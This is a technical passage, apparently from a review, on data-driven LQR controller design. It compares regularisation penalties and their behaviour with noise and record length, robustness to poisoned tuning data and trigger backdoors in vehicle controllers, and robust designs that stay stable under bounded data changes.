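Here J* is the optimal cost and M* is the matrix M for the optimal gain. The penalty adds the last term, which remains even when the noise vanishes and both factors go to 1. Esmzad and Modares object that the condition on Ψ depends on the gain that the program returns, so a designer cannot impose it beforehand and can check it only after the design.

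On the record of three transitions, the size penalty prevents the collapse about as well as the certainty-equivalence penalty does. The penalty is 43,441η for the collapsed weights (121, 120, −120) and about 1.9η for the weights that give the least-squares gain, so a tiny η is enough to prevent the collapse.

### What the size penalty pulls towards

Klädtke and colleagues analysed this penalty in the same way as the certainty-equivalence penalty. Under the same rank condition, the smallest size penalty that pairs a gain K with an apparent loop ZG is η/T times the sum of three prices:

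- The noise price is the whole effect of the certainty-equivalence penalty: it charges for the gap between the apparent loop and the least-squares model.
- ‖Σ_U^(−1/2)(K − K_rec)P^(1/2)‖², the pull towards the recorded gain. K_rec is the gain that best explains the recorded inputs as a reaction to the recorded states.
- ‖Σ_X^(−1/2)P^(1/2)‖², the exploration price, which charges for spread of the state in directions that the experiment hardly visited.

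Σ_U is the covariance of the inputs which K_rec leaves unexplained, and Σ_X that of the recorded states.

The recorded gain K_rec was not chosen for its performance. It is close to zero if the inputs were random, and close to the running controller if there was one during the experiment. Klädtke and colleagues showed the effect on a two-state system with 30 samples, recorded under a gain that barely stabilised it. As they raised the regularisation weight, the design moved away from the least-squares LQR gain and towards the recorded one, but the exploration term kept it from reaching the recorded gain.

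In the three-transition record, K_rec is 0.5, which would give an unstable loop of 1.7. The pull toward K_rec does little harm there, because all three penalties contain P, and P grows without limit near the edge of stability. Even a very large η only moves the gain from −0.795 to −0.766.

On the badly conditioned record of two samples, with inputs 1 and 2.1 from states 1 and 2, the size penalty moves the loop further from stability. The inputs nearly equal the states, so K_rec is 1.04. With the 2% error in the second next state, the unpenalised gain is −0.08 and the true loop is 1.12. Adding the penalty with η = 0.01 changes the gain to +0.08 and the loop to 1.28. The penalty reduces the weights by moving the gain towards K_rec, the gain that the recorded inputs roughly follow, which here pushes the state further from zero.

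### Why a fixed weight fades as the record grows

With a fixed η, the size penalty only delays the collapse of the gain. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian inputs and any positive amount of Gaussian process noise, the gain converges in probability to zero for any system as the number of samples grows.

The order of magnitude follows from the size of the weights that cause the collapse. This size shrinks as 1/√T because the design can spread its use of the noise over all T samples. The penalty is proportional to the squared size, so it falls as η/T, while the advantage of collapsing (an apparent cost of tr(Q) instead of the true LQR cost) stays the same.

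A longer scalar record shows when this happens. Take a = 1.2 and b = 1, with T separate transitions from random states, random inputs, both of variance 1, and noise of standard deviation 0.1. To isolate the effect of the penalty, suppose that the least-squares fit is exact. K_rec is then zero, and the program minimises

P(1 + K²) + (η/T)·P·(gap²/0.01 + K² + 1)

where the gap is the difference between ZG and 1.2 + K. As before, the noise acts as a second input, and the gap is the amount of it that the design uses. The program then compares the price of this input with the price of the real one.

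| Samples T | Price of the noise input relative to the real input, η = 1 | Gain K | True loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | −0.73 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.45 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.19 |

More data makes this design worse, and the loop is unstable beyond about 420 samples. With noise a tenth as large, the loop becomes unstable at about 42,000 samples, so a designer with cleaner data would notice the problem much later.

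The proof by Zeng and colleagues runs along the same lines. Every feasible solution costs at least tr(Q). The collapsed solution with the smallest weights costs at most

tr(Q) + η(2n + m)/σmin(S)²

where S stacks X, U and Z. With high probability σmin(S)² grows at least in proportion to T, which is the 1/T of the rough argument. The optimal value lies between these two bounds, so it must approach tr(Q), and only a gain of zero reaches that value. The proof bounds ‖K‖² by a constant over T, and hence ‖K‖ by a constant over √T. On long records the gain in the table shrinks faster than that, by a factor of ten between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, so the theorem is if anything too mild about the speed.

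Their simulation of the two-state system with spectral radius 1.01 used η = 1 and a noise variance of 1, with ten experiments for each record length. The norm of the gain went towards zero, whereas on clean data the same program, with the same η, approached the correct LQR gain. The three terms of the penalty explain both results. Clean data allow no gap, so only the pull and the exploration term remain, and these shrink as 1/T, leaving the plain LQR problem.

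### How the weights should scale

A fixed γ has the same problem. The certainty-equivalence penalty never exceeds the size penalty with the same weight, because projecting G with Π cannot make it larger. The upper bound in the proof and its conclusion therefore also hold for the squared version of the certainty-equivalence penalty. In the scalar example, γ = 1 gives almost the same gains as η = 1 at every record length.

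The unsquared version γ‖ΠG‖ weakens more slowly as the record length T grows, in proportion to 1/√T. Dörfler and colleagues proved that it exactly reproduces the least-squares design if γ is above a threshold. Because the penalty weakens with T, this threshold rises. In the scalar example it is about 1.9σ√T for noise of standard deviation σ, so with σ = 0.1 it is 1.9 for 100 samples and 19 for 10,000. If a designer tunes γ on a short record and then collects more data, the same γ can fall below the threshold.

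γ can be set large, since too large a value only returns the least-squares design. It should grow faster than T if the penalty is squared, and at least as fast as √T, with a large enough constant, if it is not. Setting ΠG = 0 removes the need to choose γ.

η has no such safe direction. If η grows in proportion to T, the penalty on the noise stays constant, and with η = T/10 the scalar design keeps a gain of −0.73 at every record length, at a cost 0.8% above the optimum. But the pull and the exploration penalty then stay constant as well, and they add to the weights Q and R that the designer chose. With inputs and states of variance 1, η/T has to be well above the noise variance to penalise the noise heavily, and well below the cost weights to preserve the control objective. When the noise is large, no value of η/T may satisfy both conditions.

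Zeng and colleagues tried η = 10T and found that the gain no longer went to zero. They present this as a sign of potential, and it shows no more than that. In their experiment, where the inputs and the noise both had variance 1, this choice raises the effective weight on the real input from 1 to about 11, while the weight on the noise input is about 10. The noise is therefore still penalised slightly less than the real input. A larger η would not help, because as η grows, the ratio of the noise's weight to the real input's weight approaches the ratio of the input variance to the noise variance, which is 1 here. More generally, according to He and colleagues, this kind of direct design is not a consistent estimator of the LQR gain without a weight that depends on the amount of data.

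### The covariance formulation and its penalty

The covariance formulation, [K; I] = ΦV with Φ = ΓΓᵀ/T, removes the noise penalty because each gain has exactly one V. It also keeps the computation small, since V does not grow with the length of the record. Klädtke and colleagues needed 1.3 seconds to solve the program in G with the size penalty for 30 samples, and 44 seconds for 120.

Zhao and colleagues add their own penalty, λ·tr(VPVᵀΦ). They derive it from the difference between two equations for the spread P, one using the program's closed loop, ZΓᵀV/T, and the other using the true loop, which also contains the averaged noise W̄ = WΓᵀ/T. Since W̄ shrinks as 1/√T, the terms that contain it only once dominate this difference for long records. Keeping VPVᵀΦ small keeps those terms small.

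This penalty combines the two earlier ones. The weights corresponding to V are G = ΓᵀV/T, which satisfy ΠG = 0. Substituting them into the size penalty gives tr(GPGᵀ) = tr(VPVᵀΦ)/T. The covariance design with weight λ is therefore the original program with an infinitely strong certainty-equivalence penalty and a size penalty of weight η = λT. Klädtke and colleagues reach the same result from the opposite direction, and are left with the pull towards the recorded gain and the exploration penalty, without the factor 1/T.

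The missing factor seems to matter less in preventing the decline on long records than has been claimed. The decline comes from the noise price, which the covariance formulation doesn't have, so its gain would not go to zero even if the penalty faded. A fading penalty may even be preferable. With [K; I] = ΦV, the penalty becomes tr([K; I]P[K; I]ᵀΦ⁻¹). For a least-squares fit, the error covariance is proportional to Φ⁻¹/T, so the penalty is the expected squared error of the fitted closed loop, apart from a factor proportional to σ²/T. This suggests choosing λ in proportion to σ²/T, which means keeping η fixed. Although a fixed η fails in the original program, it is about the right choice when there is no noise price. A fixed λ would leave a bias in the design that no amount of data removes.

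Under the model-error interpretation, a negative λ rewards gains that rely on poorly known directions. Zhao and colleagues note that adaptive controllers deliberately use such a term to explore while they run. He and colleagues describe a more recent Bayesian variant that accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the model by adding a variance term to the design. In its developers' simulations, this variant had a lower median excess cost than existing methods and stabilised the system more often.

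*Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement* (2026) supports the preference for covariances with a result on designs with probabilistic guarantees. In the covariance version, the uncertainty term shrinks in proportion to (log T)/T while the nominal term keeps its size. In the version built on the raw trajectory, the ratio of the uncertainty term to the nominal term does not shrink, so more data does not tighten the guarantee in relative terms.

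### The ridge penalty

None of this helps when Φ is close to singular, because the covariance formulation inverts it. Zhang and colleagues replace ΓΓᵀ in the inverted matrix with ΓΓᵀ + αI and write [K; I] = ΨΞ, where Ψ = (ΓΓᵀ + αI)/T. This Ψ is invertible for every α > 0, whatever data were recorded. It is unrelated to the error term Ψ of De Persis and Tesi.

The equivalence with an indirect design again takes one line. The program uses ZΓᵀΞ/T as the closed loop, and inserting Ξ = Ψ⁻¹[K; I] gives

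ZΓᵀ(ΓΓᵀ + αI)⁻¹[K; I] = [B̂ Â][K; I]

where [B̂ Â] is now the model that minimises ‖Z − [B A]Γ‖² + α‖[B A]‖², with squared norms that sum the squares of all entries. Statisticians know this fit as ridge regression. The direct program with the ridge term and the indirect design with a ridge fit therefore return the same gain.

The protection is easiest to see one direction at a time. The singular value decomposition splits Γ into separate directions, each with a singular value s that measures how strongly the experiment excited it. Least squares multiplies an error in Z along such a direction by 1/s. With the ridge penalty, the factor is the one from the one-number fit:

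s/(s² + α)

For s = 0.01, the factor is 100 without the penalty and about 1 with α = 0.01. For large s it stays close to 1/s, so the penalty hardly changes well-excited directions. The factor is largest at s = √α, where it equals 1/(2√α), and no record can produce a larger one. With α = 0.01, errors in Z are therefore multiplied by at most 5 in the model. Errors in X and U have no equally simple bound, because they change the directions themselves.

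The penalty also multiplies the true model's contribution to the fit along each direction by s²/(s² + α). For s = 0.01 and α = 0.01, this factor is about 0.01, so the fit discards about 99% of both the correct information and the error in that direction.

Both effects show up in the badly conditioned record, whose singular values are 3.2 and 0.031. With the 2% error in the second next state, the designs give:

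| Design | Fitted a, b | Gain K | True loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, or any γ | 0.2, 2 | −0.08 | 1.12 |
| Size penalty, η = 0.01 | 0.2, 2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Ridge penalty, α = 0.01 | 1.02, 1.21 | −0.57 | 0.63 |

The data fix the sum a + b at about 2.2 but contain little information about a and b separately. Least squares therefore splits the sum according to the error in the data. The ridge fit is mostly unaffected by that error and gives the smallest model with the right sum, in which a and b are nearly equal. The true values, 1.2 and 1, happen to be nearly equal too.

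In a different system, the penalty can make the loop unstable even when the data contain no errors. Suppose a = 1.9 and b = 0.3, with the same states and inputs. Least squares then recovers both numbers exactly, and LQR gives a gain of −4.6 and a loop of 0.51. The ridge fit with α = 0.01 gives a = 1.13 and b = 1.03, which lead to a gain of −0.72 and a true loop of 1.68, which is unstable.

### When shrinking makes an unstable system look stable

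Ridge regression pulls the estimated model towards zero, and a system with A = 0 is as stable as possible. This bias can therefore be dangerous when the real system is unstable without control. Suppose a = 1.2 and the designer, who knows that b = 1, estimates a from a single noise-free transition starting at state 1. With α = 0.5 the estimate is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so the fitted system returns to zero without any control.

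How much damage this does depends on the input weight in LQR. If the weight is small, LQR uses control even on a stable system, to speed up its return to equilibrium. If the weight is large, LQR leaves a stable system almost alone, but an unstable system always needs a certain minimum of control.

| Input weight R | Gain and loop for a = 1.2 | Gain for a = 0.8 | True loop with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
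| 1 | −0.79, 0.41 | −0.46 | 0.74 |
| 10 | −0.49, 0.71 | −0.14 | 1.06 |
| 100 | −0.38, 0.82 | −0.02 | 1.18 |

With R = 100 the controller barely acts, and the state grows by 18% per step. A check on the fitted model would not reveal this, because the fitted loop is comfortably stable in all three rows.

More data removes this bias, unlike the problem with a fixed η. ΓΓᵀ grows with the record while α stays the same, so ten such transitions already give an estimate of 1.14. The ridge penalty has the strongest effect where data are scarce, and its effect disappears as they accumulate, so the estimate is consistent without rescaling α.

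### The ridge penalty in simulation

Zhang and colleagues compared their design with the covariance penalty of Zhao and colleagues on a system with four states and one input. The input acts directly on the first state only. The system is unstable, but no state grows by more than about 2% per step. They ran 100 trials with records of ten samples and noise of standard deviation 0.1, and tried 16 values between 0 and 1 for each weight.

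The ridge design stabilised the system in 89% of trials at its best weight, and its lowest median excess cost was 72%. The covariance penalty did worse on both measures, and for some weights it stabilised the system in fewer than half of the trials. Using both penalties together raised the best stabilisation rate to 93% (with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.3) and lowered the best median excess cost to 69% (with λ = 0.03 and α = 0.04), but no single pair of weights achieved both.

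With only five samples, the minimum for identifying this system, the covariance penalty stabilised it in about 20% of trials and the ridge design in more than 70%. At 200 samples both reached 100% and came close to the optimal cost. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to conditioning: α improves the condition number of the matrix that the design inverts, whereas λ does not change it. They also warn that a very long record can become badly conditioned again, because an unstable system's state diverges and a stable one's decays.

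The comparison somewhat favours the ridge design. The input weight R was 0.001, and a model that wrongly looks stable does least harm when the input weight is small. The smallest nonzero λ on the grid was 0.01. Since the inputs had variance 1, this already raises the effective input weight about tenfold, so a finer grid might have improved the results for the covariance penalty. The 89% and 72% are also the best values over the whole grid, and a designer who doesn't know the true system can't tell which grid points give them. The difference between 89% and 93% is four trials in a hundred, which could be due to chance.

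In a second test, Zhang and colleagues used random weights instead of tuned ones. They drew 1,000 random systems with three states and one input, gave each a weight between 0 and 1, and ran 50 trials of ten samples per system. The table gives the number of systems that each method failed to stabilise in any of the 50 trials.

| Noise standard deviation | Covariance penalty never succeeded | Ridge penalty never succeeded | Neither ever succeeded |
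|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | 171 | 81 | 76 |

The ridge penalty worked on many of the systems where the covariance penalty failed, while the opposite was rare. But equal values of the two weights are not equally strong, because λ adds to the cost and α to the sum of squares in the data. The ridge penalty's advantage on short records is probably real, since it is so large at five samples, but its size in this test depends partly on how the weights were scaled.

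## How much protection regularisation has been shown to give

Most results supporting the penalties concern noise, meaning random errors or disturbances that acted on the system during the experiment. Deliberate changes to the data differ from noise in ways that affect the proofs.

### Changes made after the experiment

A disturbance during the experiment changes the real state, and all later samples follow from that changed state. If someone alters the record afterwards, the later states do not follow from the altered ones, and the recorded inputs may differ from those the system received. According to Sasahara, these two differences are why the analysis by Dörfler and colleagues does not directly extend to deliberate changes to the data.

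The gap is narrower than this suggests. If ΔZ and ΔΓ are the changes to Z and Γ, the altered record still satisfies

Z + ΔZ = [B A](Γ + ΔΓ) + W, with W = ΔZ − [B A]ΔΓ

This has the same form as a record with process noise W. Dörfler and colleagues assume nothing about the statistics of W, so their algebra still works. But a limit on the changes no longer gives a limit on W, because W now depends on the unknown A and B. Arguments that rely on averaging also fail, because W can be deliberately chosen to follow the inputs sample by sample.

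### A condition that guarantees stability

Sasahara measures the changes with a signal-to-perturbation ratio

μ = min(‖Z‖/‖ΔZ‖, σmin(Γ)/‖ΔΓ‖)

where Z and Γ are the clean data. If μ is 100, the changes amount to at most 1% of ‖Z‖ and at most 1% of σmin(Γ).

Suppose the designer solves the program with the altered data and obtains K, G and P, with M = GPGᵀ as before. The clean record determines the system through [B A] = ZΓ†, so the true closed loop is

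A + BK = [B A](Γ + ΔΓ)G = Z(I + Γ†ΔΓ)G

The program used (Z + ΔZ)G instead, and its constraint ensures that

(Z + ΔZ)M(Z + ΔZ)ᵀ − P + I ⪯ 0

The identity matrix I acts as a safety margin, since the true loop would be stable without it. Putting the true loop in place of (Z + ΔZ)G changes the first term by a matrix whose norm is at most

2‖Z‖²‖M‖(2/μ + 1/μ²)

Half of this comes from ΔZ and half from ΔΓ. If the total is below 1, the margin absorbs it and the true loop is stable. Solving for μ gives Sasahara's condition:

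μ > 1 / (√(1 + 1/(2‖Z‖²‖M‖)) − 1)

If ‖Z‖²‖M‖ is 1, μ must exceed about 4.4, so the condition allows changes of up to 22%. If the product is 10, μ must exceed about 40, which allows changes of up to 2.5%. For larger products, the required μ is roughly four times the product.

The product has a lower limit. Since G must reproduce the identity from the recorded states and P is at least I, ‖M‖ is at least 1/‖X‖². If the recorded states neither grow nor die out, ‖Z‖ and ‖X‖ are about equal, so the product is at least about 1. So no penalty can make the condition allow changes much larger than a fifth of σmin(Γ).

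The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be very cautious. In the earlier example of 100 transitions from state 1, with errors in the next states that make the input look weaker than it is, the condition guarantees stability up to ε ≈ 0.075 for LQR with both weights at 1 and any γ above zero. The loop stays stable up to about 0.8, and both figures are the same for a longer record.

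### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that a small M is enough for stability. The weight γ doesn't appear in the condition, and the proof uses only the constraints of the program, so the result holds for any penalty or none. Sasahara then argues, without proof, that the certainty-equivalence penalty keeps G and P small, and therefore keeps M small.

The three-transition record shows how far it holds. The only error there is 0.01 in one next state, which gives μ = 270.

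| γ | True closed loop | ‖Z‖²‖M‖ | μ that the condition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 316,000 | 1.3 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.57 | 11,100 | 44,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.43 | 186 | 740 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 15.9 | 64 |
| very large | 0.41 | 14.1 | 57 |

Here the penalty greatly reduces M, and the condition guarantees stability once γ reaches 0.01. All of the reduction comes from G, since P rises from 1 to 1.2. The loop is already stable at much smaller values of γ, where the condition does not guarantee it.

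On the badly conditioned record with inputs 1 and 2.1, the penalty can't reduce M, because Π is zero. With the 2% error in the second next state, the product is about 16,000 and the condition requires a μ of about 63,000. The actual μ is 50, so the condition gives no guarantee, which is correct because that loop is unstable. Sasahara also concludes that designers should prefer data with a large σmin(Γ).

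The size penalty is more directly connected to the condition. It penalises tr(M), which is an upper bound on ‖M‖, the quantity the condition depends on.

A designer knows M, which the program returns, and the altered Z and Γ, but not the clean Z and Γ or the changes ΔZ and ΔΓ. The designer can still use the condition by assuming that no entry changed by more than ε. Then ‖ΔZ‖ is at most ε√(nT) and ‖ΔΓ‖ at most ε√((n+m)T), and the clean ‖Z‖ and σmin(Γ) differ from the recorded values by no more than these amounts. The designer does not need to know A and B, but the assumed ε must be right. With three states, one input and eight samples, ‖ΔΓ‖ can reach 5.7ε, so the clean σmin(Γ) must exceed about 25ε even if the product is 1.

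### Measured success rates and costs

Sasahara tested the penalty γ‖ΠG‖² on the six small benchmark systems described earlier, with 20 trials per setting. For each system, the table shows the effect of raising γ a hundredfold for a fixed size of change to the data, measured relative to the largest entry of each data matrix. The last column gives the cost of the learned controller divided by that of the ideal LQR controller, averaged over trials.

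| System | ε | γ | Attack success rate | Relative cost under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor position | 0.001 | 0.01 to 1 | 1.00 to 0.30 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Suspension | 0.0001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 1.00 to 0 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.001 | 0.01 to 1 | 1.00 to 0.05 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.00001 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 1.00 to 0 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Ball and beam | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1.00 to 0.05 | 1.03 to 1.00 |
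| Three tanks | 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 1.00 to 0.30 | 1.06 to 1.00 |

In every system, the success rate falls steeply and the cost does not rise. For the pendulum, which Sasahara examined over a wider range, the relative cost under noise also improved, from 6.22 at γ = 0.0001 to 1.00 at γ = 100.

It makes sense that this protection does not worsen performance, because as γ grows, the design approaches the least-squares design, whose excess cost under small random errors grows only with the square of the error. But the least-squares design also depends on the data, so once γ is large enough, raising it further cannot lower the success rate.

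A drop from 20 failures in 20 trials to 6 is far larger than chance would produce, but 20 trials are too few to estimate the remaining risk precisely. Zero failures in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and 6 failures with a rate of about 12% to 54%.

Sasahara measured the cost under random noise that left the loop stable, and the attacks' success rate under worst-case changes. The cost figures therefore don't show how well a controller performs if a worst-case change damages it without destabilising it. An attack that leaves a scalar loop at 0.99 counts as a failure, although P is then 50 times as large as with a loop of 0.

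Each row also covers only one ε, and Sasahara chose a separate range of γ for each system. A weight of γ = 0.01 prevented every failure in the suspension but none in the motor or the pendulum, though the changes to the suspension data were ten times smaller. Larger changes still destabilise the loops. With γ = 1, the search often succeeded in most of the systems for ε between 0.001 and 0.01. The penalty therefore lets a design tolerate larger changes, but does not remove the weakness.

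The search for the worst change is local, so the true success rates could be higher. A penalty could lower the measured rate by making the search harder without making the design safer. Sasahara's 2023 study gives some reason to doubt that this explains the whole effect. In that study, random changes, which don't depend on a gradient, had to be about ten times as large as computed ones to succeed. If that ratio held as γ grew, the random changes also had to become larger.

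### The two penalties under the same changes

The 2023 study also tested the size penalty on its pendulum and ten-sample records. When either weight was raised, larger changes were needed to destabilise the loop.

To compare the penalties fairly, Sasahara chose γ = 0.1 and η = 0.00001, which gave almost the same closed-loop cost. The size penalty led to fewer unstable loops at every ε. This fits the stability condition, since the size penalty also acts on the part of G that determines the gain, which the γ penalty does not affect.

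The comparison still covers only one pair of weights on one system. Every γ gives the optimal cost on clean data, so if Sasahara matched the costs there, a larger γ would have matched equally well and might have narrowed the difference. The records are also too short to show the main weakness of the size penalty, which is that its effect fades as the record grows if η is fixed.

### Controllers altered to react to a trigger

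Altered tuning data can cause harms other than instability. In *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues studied data that make a controller behave normally until a particular physical signal appears, then strongly amplify that signal. They looked at adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's distance from the one ahead, and lane keeping. For each they tuned an LQR controller and a PID controller, whose three gains act on the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

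The measure of harm was the peak gain, the largest factor by which the closed loop amplifies a signal of any frequency. It is given in decibels, where 0 dB means no amplification and each additional 6 dB roughly doubles the amplification. The reported figure is the lowest peak gain found as the regularisation weight was varied between 0.01 and 100.

| Controller | Peak gain without penalty | Lowest peak gain with penalty |
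|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 3.3 dB | 0.93 dB |
| Cruise control, LQR | 14.31 dB | 14.31 dB |
| Lane keeping, PID | 7.96 dB | 3.67 dB |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 5.44 dB | 0 dB |

The penalty helped in three cases and did nothing in the worst one, where the loop amplifies the signal about fivefold. (An appendix gives 7.96 dB for the lane-keeping LQR controller, so the last two rows may be the wrong way round.)

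Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the controllers to the effect of very large penalty weights. The PID penalty applies to the gains themselves and drives them to zero whatever the data contain. The LQR controller uses the certainty-equivalence penalty, which leads to the least-squares LQR gain, and the altered data can still influence that gain. If the altered data fit some linear system almost exactly, this penalty has little effect, which might explain the cruise-control result.

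The PID figures also need some caution. A controller with zero gains is perfectly insensitive to its data but does nothing, and Burbano and colleagues don't report how well the penalised controllers still keep their distance or their lane. A designer would also have to know the attack to find the weight that gives the lowest value.

Their second defence, robust optimisation, minimises the cost on the recorded data while limiting the peak gain for every change of up to ε per entry. They prove that the limit holds as long as no entry has been changed by more than ε. They tested it on the LQR cruise controller, the case in which the penalty had failed. With altered data, the frequency response stayed very close to that of the ordinary LQR controller designed from clean data, and the attacker caused no crashes in several simulations. They plot the response but give no peak gain to compare with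 14.31 dB.

### Choosing the weight without knowing the attack

The weight γ is the easiest to choose, because a designer can raise it until ZG agrees with Â + B̂K without guessing the size or pattern of the changes. In a data-driven predictive controller, however, too large a weight can do harm. *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations* (2021) tested a controller that planned 20 steps ahead on 100 data sets with 5% noise. Large weights gave poor performance, but a wide range of smaller weights worked equally well, so a coarse search was enough.

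The weights η and α involve a trade-off and need to suit the data. Designers commonly choose them by k-fold cross-validation, which divides the record into k parts, fits on all but one, measures the prediction error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. They then pick the weight with the smallest total error. *Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) describes a version fast enough to run in real time and shows that the right weight depends on the kind of error. With measurement noise alone, poorly conditioned data are not reason enough for a penalty, but with process noise and little data, a penalty helps a great deal.

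*An overview of systems-theoretic guarantees in data-driven model predictive control* (2024) describes one scheme that removes the need for one of the regularisation weights by splitting the optimisation into two steps, and another that avoids tuning any regularisation weight by minimising the prediction error due to noise.

Cross-validation can miss deliberate changes to the record. In the record of 100 transitions, the worst pattern of errors leaves data that exactly fit a linear system with a = 1.2 and b = 1 − ε. Every part of the record then predicts every other part perfectly, so cross-validation gives no reason to add a penalty. Shinohara and colleagues proved that, in their setting, such changes cannot be detected from the dataset alone. A few new measurements that nobody could have altered would help more. For example, a single transition from state 1 with input 1 would end at 2.2,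 while the fitted model predicts 2.2 − ε.

Without trusted measurements, the designer has to take ε from outside the record, for example from the accuracy of the sensors. One way to compare weights is then to compute M for each and find the largest ε for which Sasahara's condition still holds, which needs only the record. The other is to repeat the earlier worst-case search on simulated records for each weight and count the failures. The second method is less cautious, but it relies on the fitted model, which the altered data may have distorted. It also needs more trials than Sasahara used, because reliably telling a 5% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 75 simulated records for each weight.

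The designer has to decide how much performance to give up for stability. When Zhang and colleagues combined two penalties on a four-state system, the weights that stabilised it in the most trials were about seven times as large as those that gave the lowest median cost.

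## Designs that stay stable for every bounded change

A penalty makes a destabilising gain less likely, while robust design rules one out if the designer can bound the error in the recorded data. The designer considers every system that could have produced the data within that bound and looks for one gain that stabilises them all. The true system is among them, but the designer cannot tell which it is, as Kaminaga and Sasahara (2026) point out in *Scalable Outer Approximation of Minkowski Sums of Matrix Ellipsoids for Data-Driven Control*.

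Least squares fits the earlier record of 100 transitions, with errors in the worst pattern, exactly with a = 1.2 and b = 1 − ε. Suppose the designer knows that each next state may be off by up to ε and that the rest of the record is exact. The squared errors then sum to at most 100ε². In the (a, b) plane, the systems that fit the record within this limit fill a disc of radius ε around the least-squares fit. For ε = 0.3 the centre is (1.2, 0.7), and the gain −1.71 keeps the closed loop of every system in the disc between −0.60 and 0.60. The true system's closed loop is −0.51.

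Beyond ε = 0.43, no gain stabilises the whole disc. At ε = 0.46, for example, the record is compatible with both b = 1, which needs K above −2.2, and b = 0.08, which needs K below −2.5, so no gain works for both. The LQR design from the same record happens to stay stable up to about ε = 0.8, but the designer has no way of knowing that.

### From an error bound to a condition on the system

Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, extend this idea to several states and to errors in X, U and Z alike. Let Y stack Z, −X and −U, and let Δ stack the errors in the same way. The clean data obey the system equation, so [I A B](Y − Δ) = 0, or

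[I A B]Y = [I A B]Δ

Suppose the spectral norm of Δ is at most δ, so that ΔΔᵀ ⪯ δ²I. Multiplying each side of the equation by its own transpose then removes the unknown Δ:

[I A B]YYᵀ[I A B]ᵀ ⪯ δ²[I A B][I A B]ᵀ

With N = δ²I − YYᵀ, this becomes

[I A B] N [I A B]ᵀ ⪰ 0

This is a quadratic matrix inequality in the unknowns A and B, and the designer knows N. Kaminaga and Sasahara prove that the inequality is exact under such a bound, because for every A and B that satisfy it, some allowed Δ makes them consistent with the recorded data.

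The inequality also preserves the shape of the uncertainty. The set of systems is long in directions the experiment hardly excited and short in the others. According to *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025), methods that first identify a model typically put a single norm bound on its error, which can lose this shape and make the design more conservative.

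### One condition for all of them

The stability certificate is a positive definite matrix P with

P − (A+BK)P(A+BK)ᵀ ≻ 0

P describes an ellipsoid of states that the closed loop maps strictly inside itself. Robust design requires one K and one P that work for all systems consistent with the data. This is stricter than letting each system have its own P, but it also keeps the loop stable if the real system drifts within that set during operation.

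The certificate can take the same form as the data inequality:

[I A B] C [I A B]ᵀ ≻ 0

Here C is block diagonal, with blocks P and −[I; K]P[I; K]ᵀ. Every A and B that satisfy the inequality with N must now also satisfy the one with C. That is a demand on infinitely many systems, and the matrix S-lemma replaces it with a search for two numbers, α ≥ 0 and β > 0, such that

C − αN ⪰ diag(βI, 0)

Multiplying by [I A B] from the left and by its transpose from the right shows that this is enough. For any consistent system the N term is not negative, so the C term is at least βI. The lemma also proves the converse, which is harder. If one P and K work for all consistent systems, such an α and β exist, so the condition is no more conservative than requiring one P and K to work for all of them.

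The standard lemma, which van Waarde and colleagues use for noisy data, requires the set of systems to be shaped like an ellipsoid. Errors in X and U can break this requirement. The lower-right block of N is then δ²I − ΓΓᵀ, up to the order of rows, and has positive eigenvalues if σmin(Γ) is below δ. Earlier work assumed that the signal was strong enough to prevent this. Kaminaga and Sasahara proved a version of the lemma that instead places its requirements on C, which always meets them. They also proved that the condition has no solution unless the lower-right block of N is negative semidefinite, so data that are too noisy give no controller.

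The matrix C still contains the product KPKᵀ. Substituting L = KP and rearranging makes the condition linear in P, L, α and β. It can then be solved as a semidefinite program, which gives the gain K = LP⁻¹. For a single norm bound, the size of this program does not depend on the length of the record.

The condition can yield a stabilising gain even when the data do not identify the system. Kaminaga and Sasahara tested an aircraft model with four states and two inputs on five samples, one fewer than are needed to identify the system. Only the state readings contained errors, and the second input was zero throughout. The program found a stabilising gain that does not use the second input.

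### The guarantee for entrywise changes and its price

Sasahara combines this condition with the direct LQR program, minimising the LQR cost under both sets of constraints. Sasahara proves that the resulting gain stabilises the true system for every change of at most ε per entry, and that with clean data its cost is at most the value the program returns.

The constraints also bound the cost. Sasahara requires β ≥ 1, so P is at least (A+BK)P(A+BK)ᵀ + I for every system consistent with the data. P is therefore an upper bound on the spread of the state in each of these systems, and the returned cost is an upper bound on the cost for each, including the true one. Because the program minimises this worst-case cost, its controllers can have a high cost even when the data are almost right.

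The proof has to convert the limit on each entry of Δ into a limit on its norm. Δ has (2n+m)T entries, so its norm is at most ε√((2n+m)T), which is about 9.5ε for n = 4, m = 1 and T = 10. The set of matrices within this norm limit is much larger than the set within the entrywise limit. It includes matrices with an error of 9.5ε in a single entry, and matrices whose squared entries add up to nine times the most the entrywise limit allows. The gain has to withstand all of these, and no solution exists unless σmin(Γ) is at least 9.5ε.

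The factor grows with T, but for a steadily excited system σmin(Γ) also grows roughly as √T, so a longer record does not in itself make the condition harder to meet. In the clean version of the 100-transition record, with errors possible in all three matrices, some gain keeps the system stable under every entrywise change up to ε = 0.23. The condition yields a gain only up to ε = 0.18.

Sasahara tested the design on the six benchmark systems. The table gives the true cost of the robust controller divided by the optimal LQR cost. A dash means the program had no solution.

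| System | ε = 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
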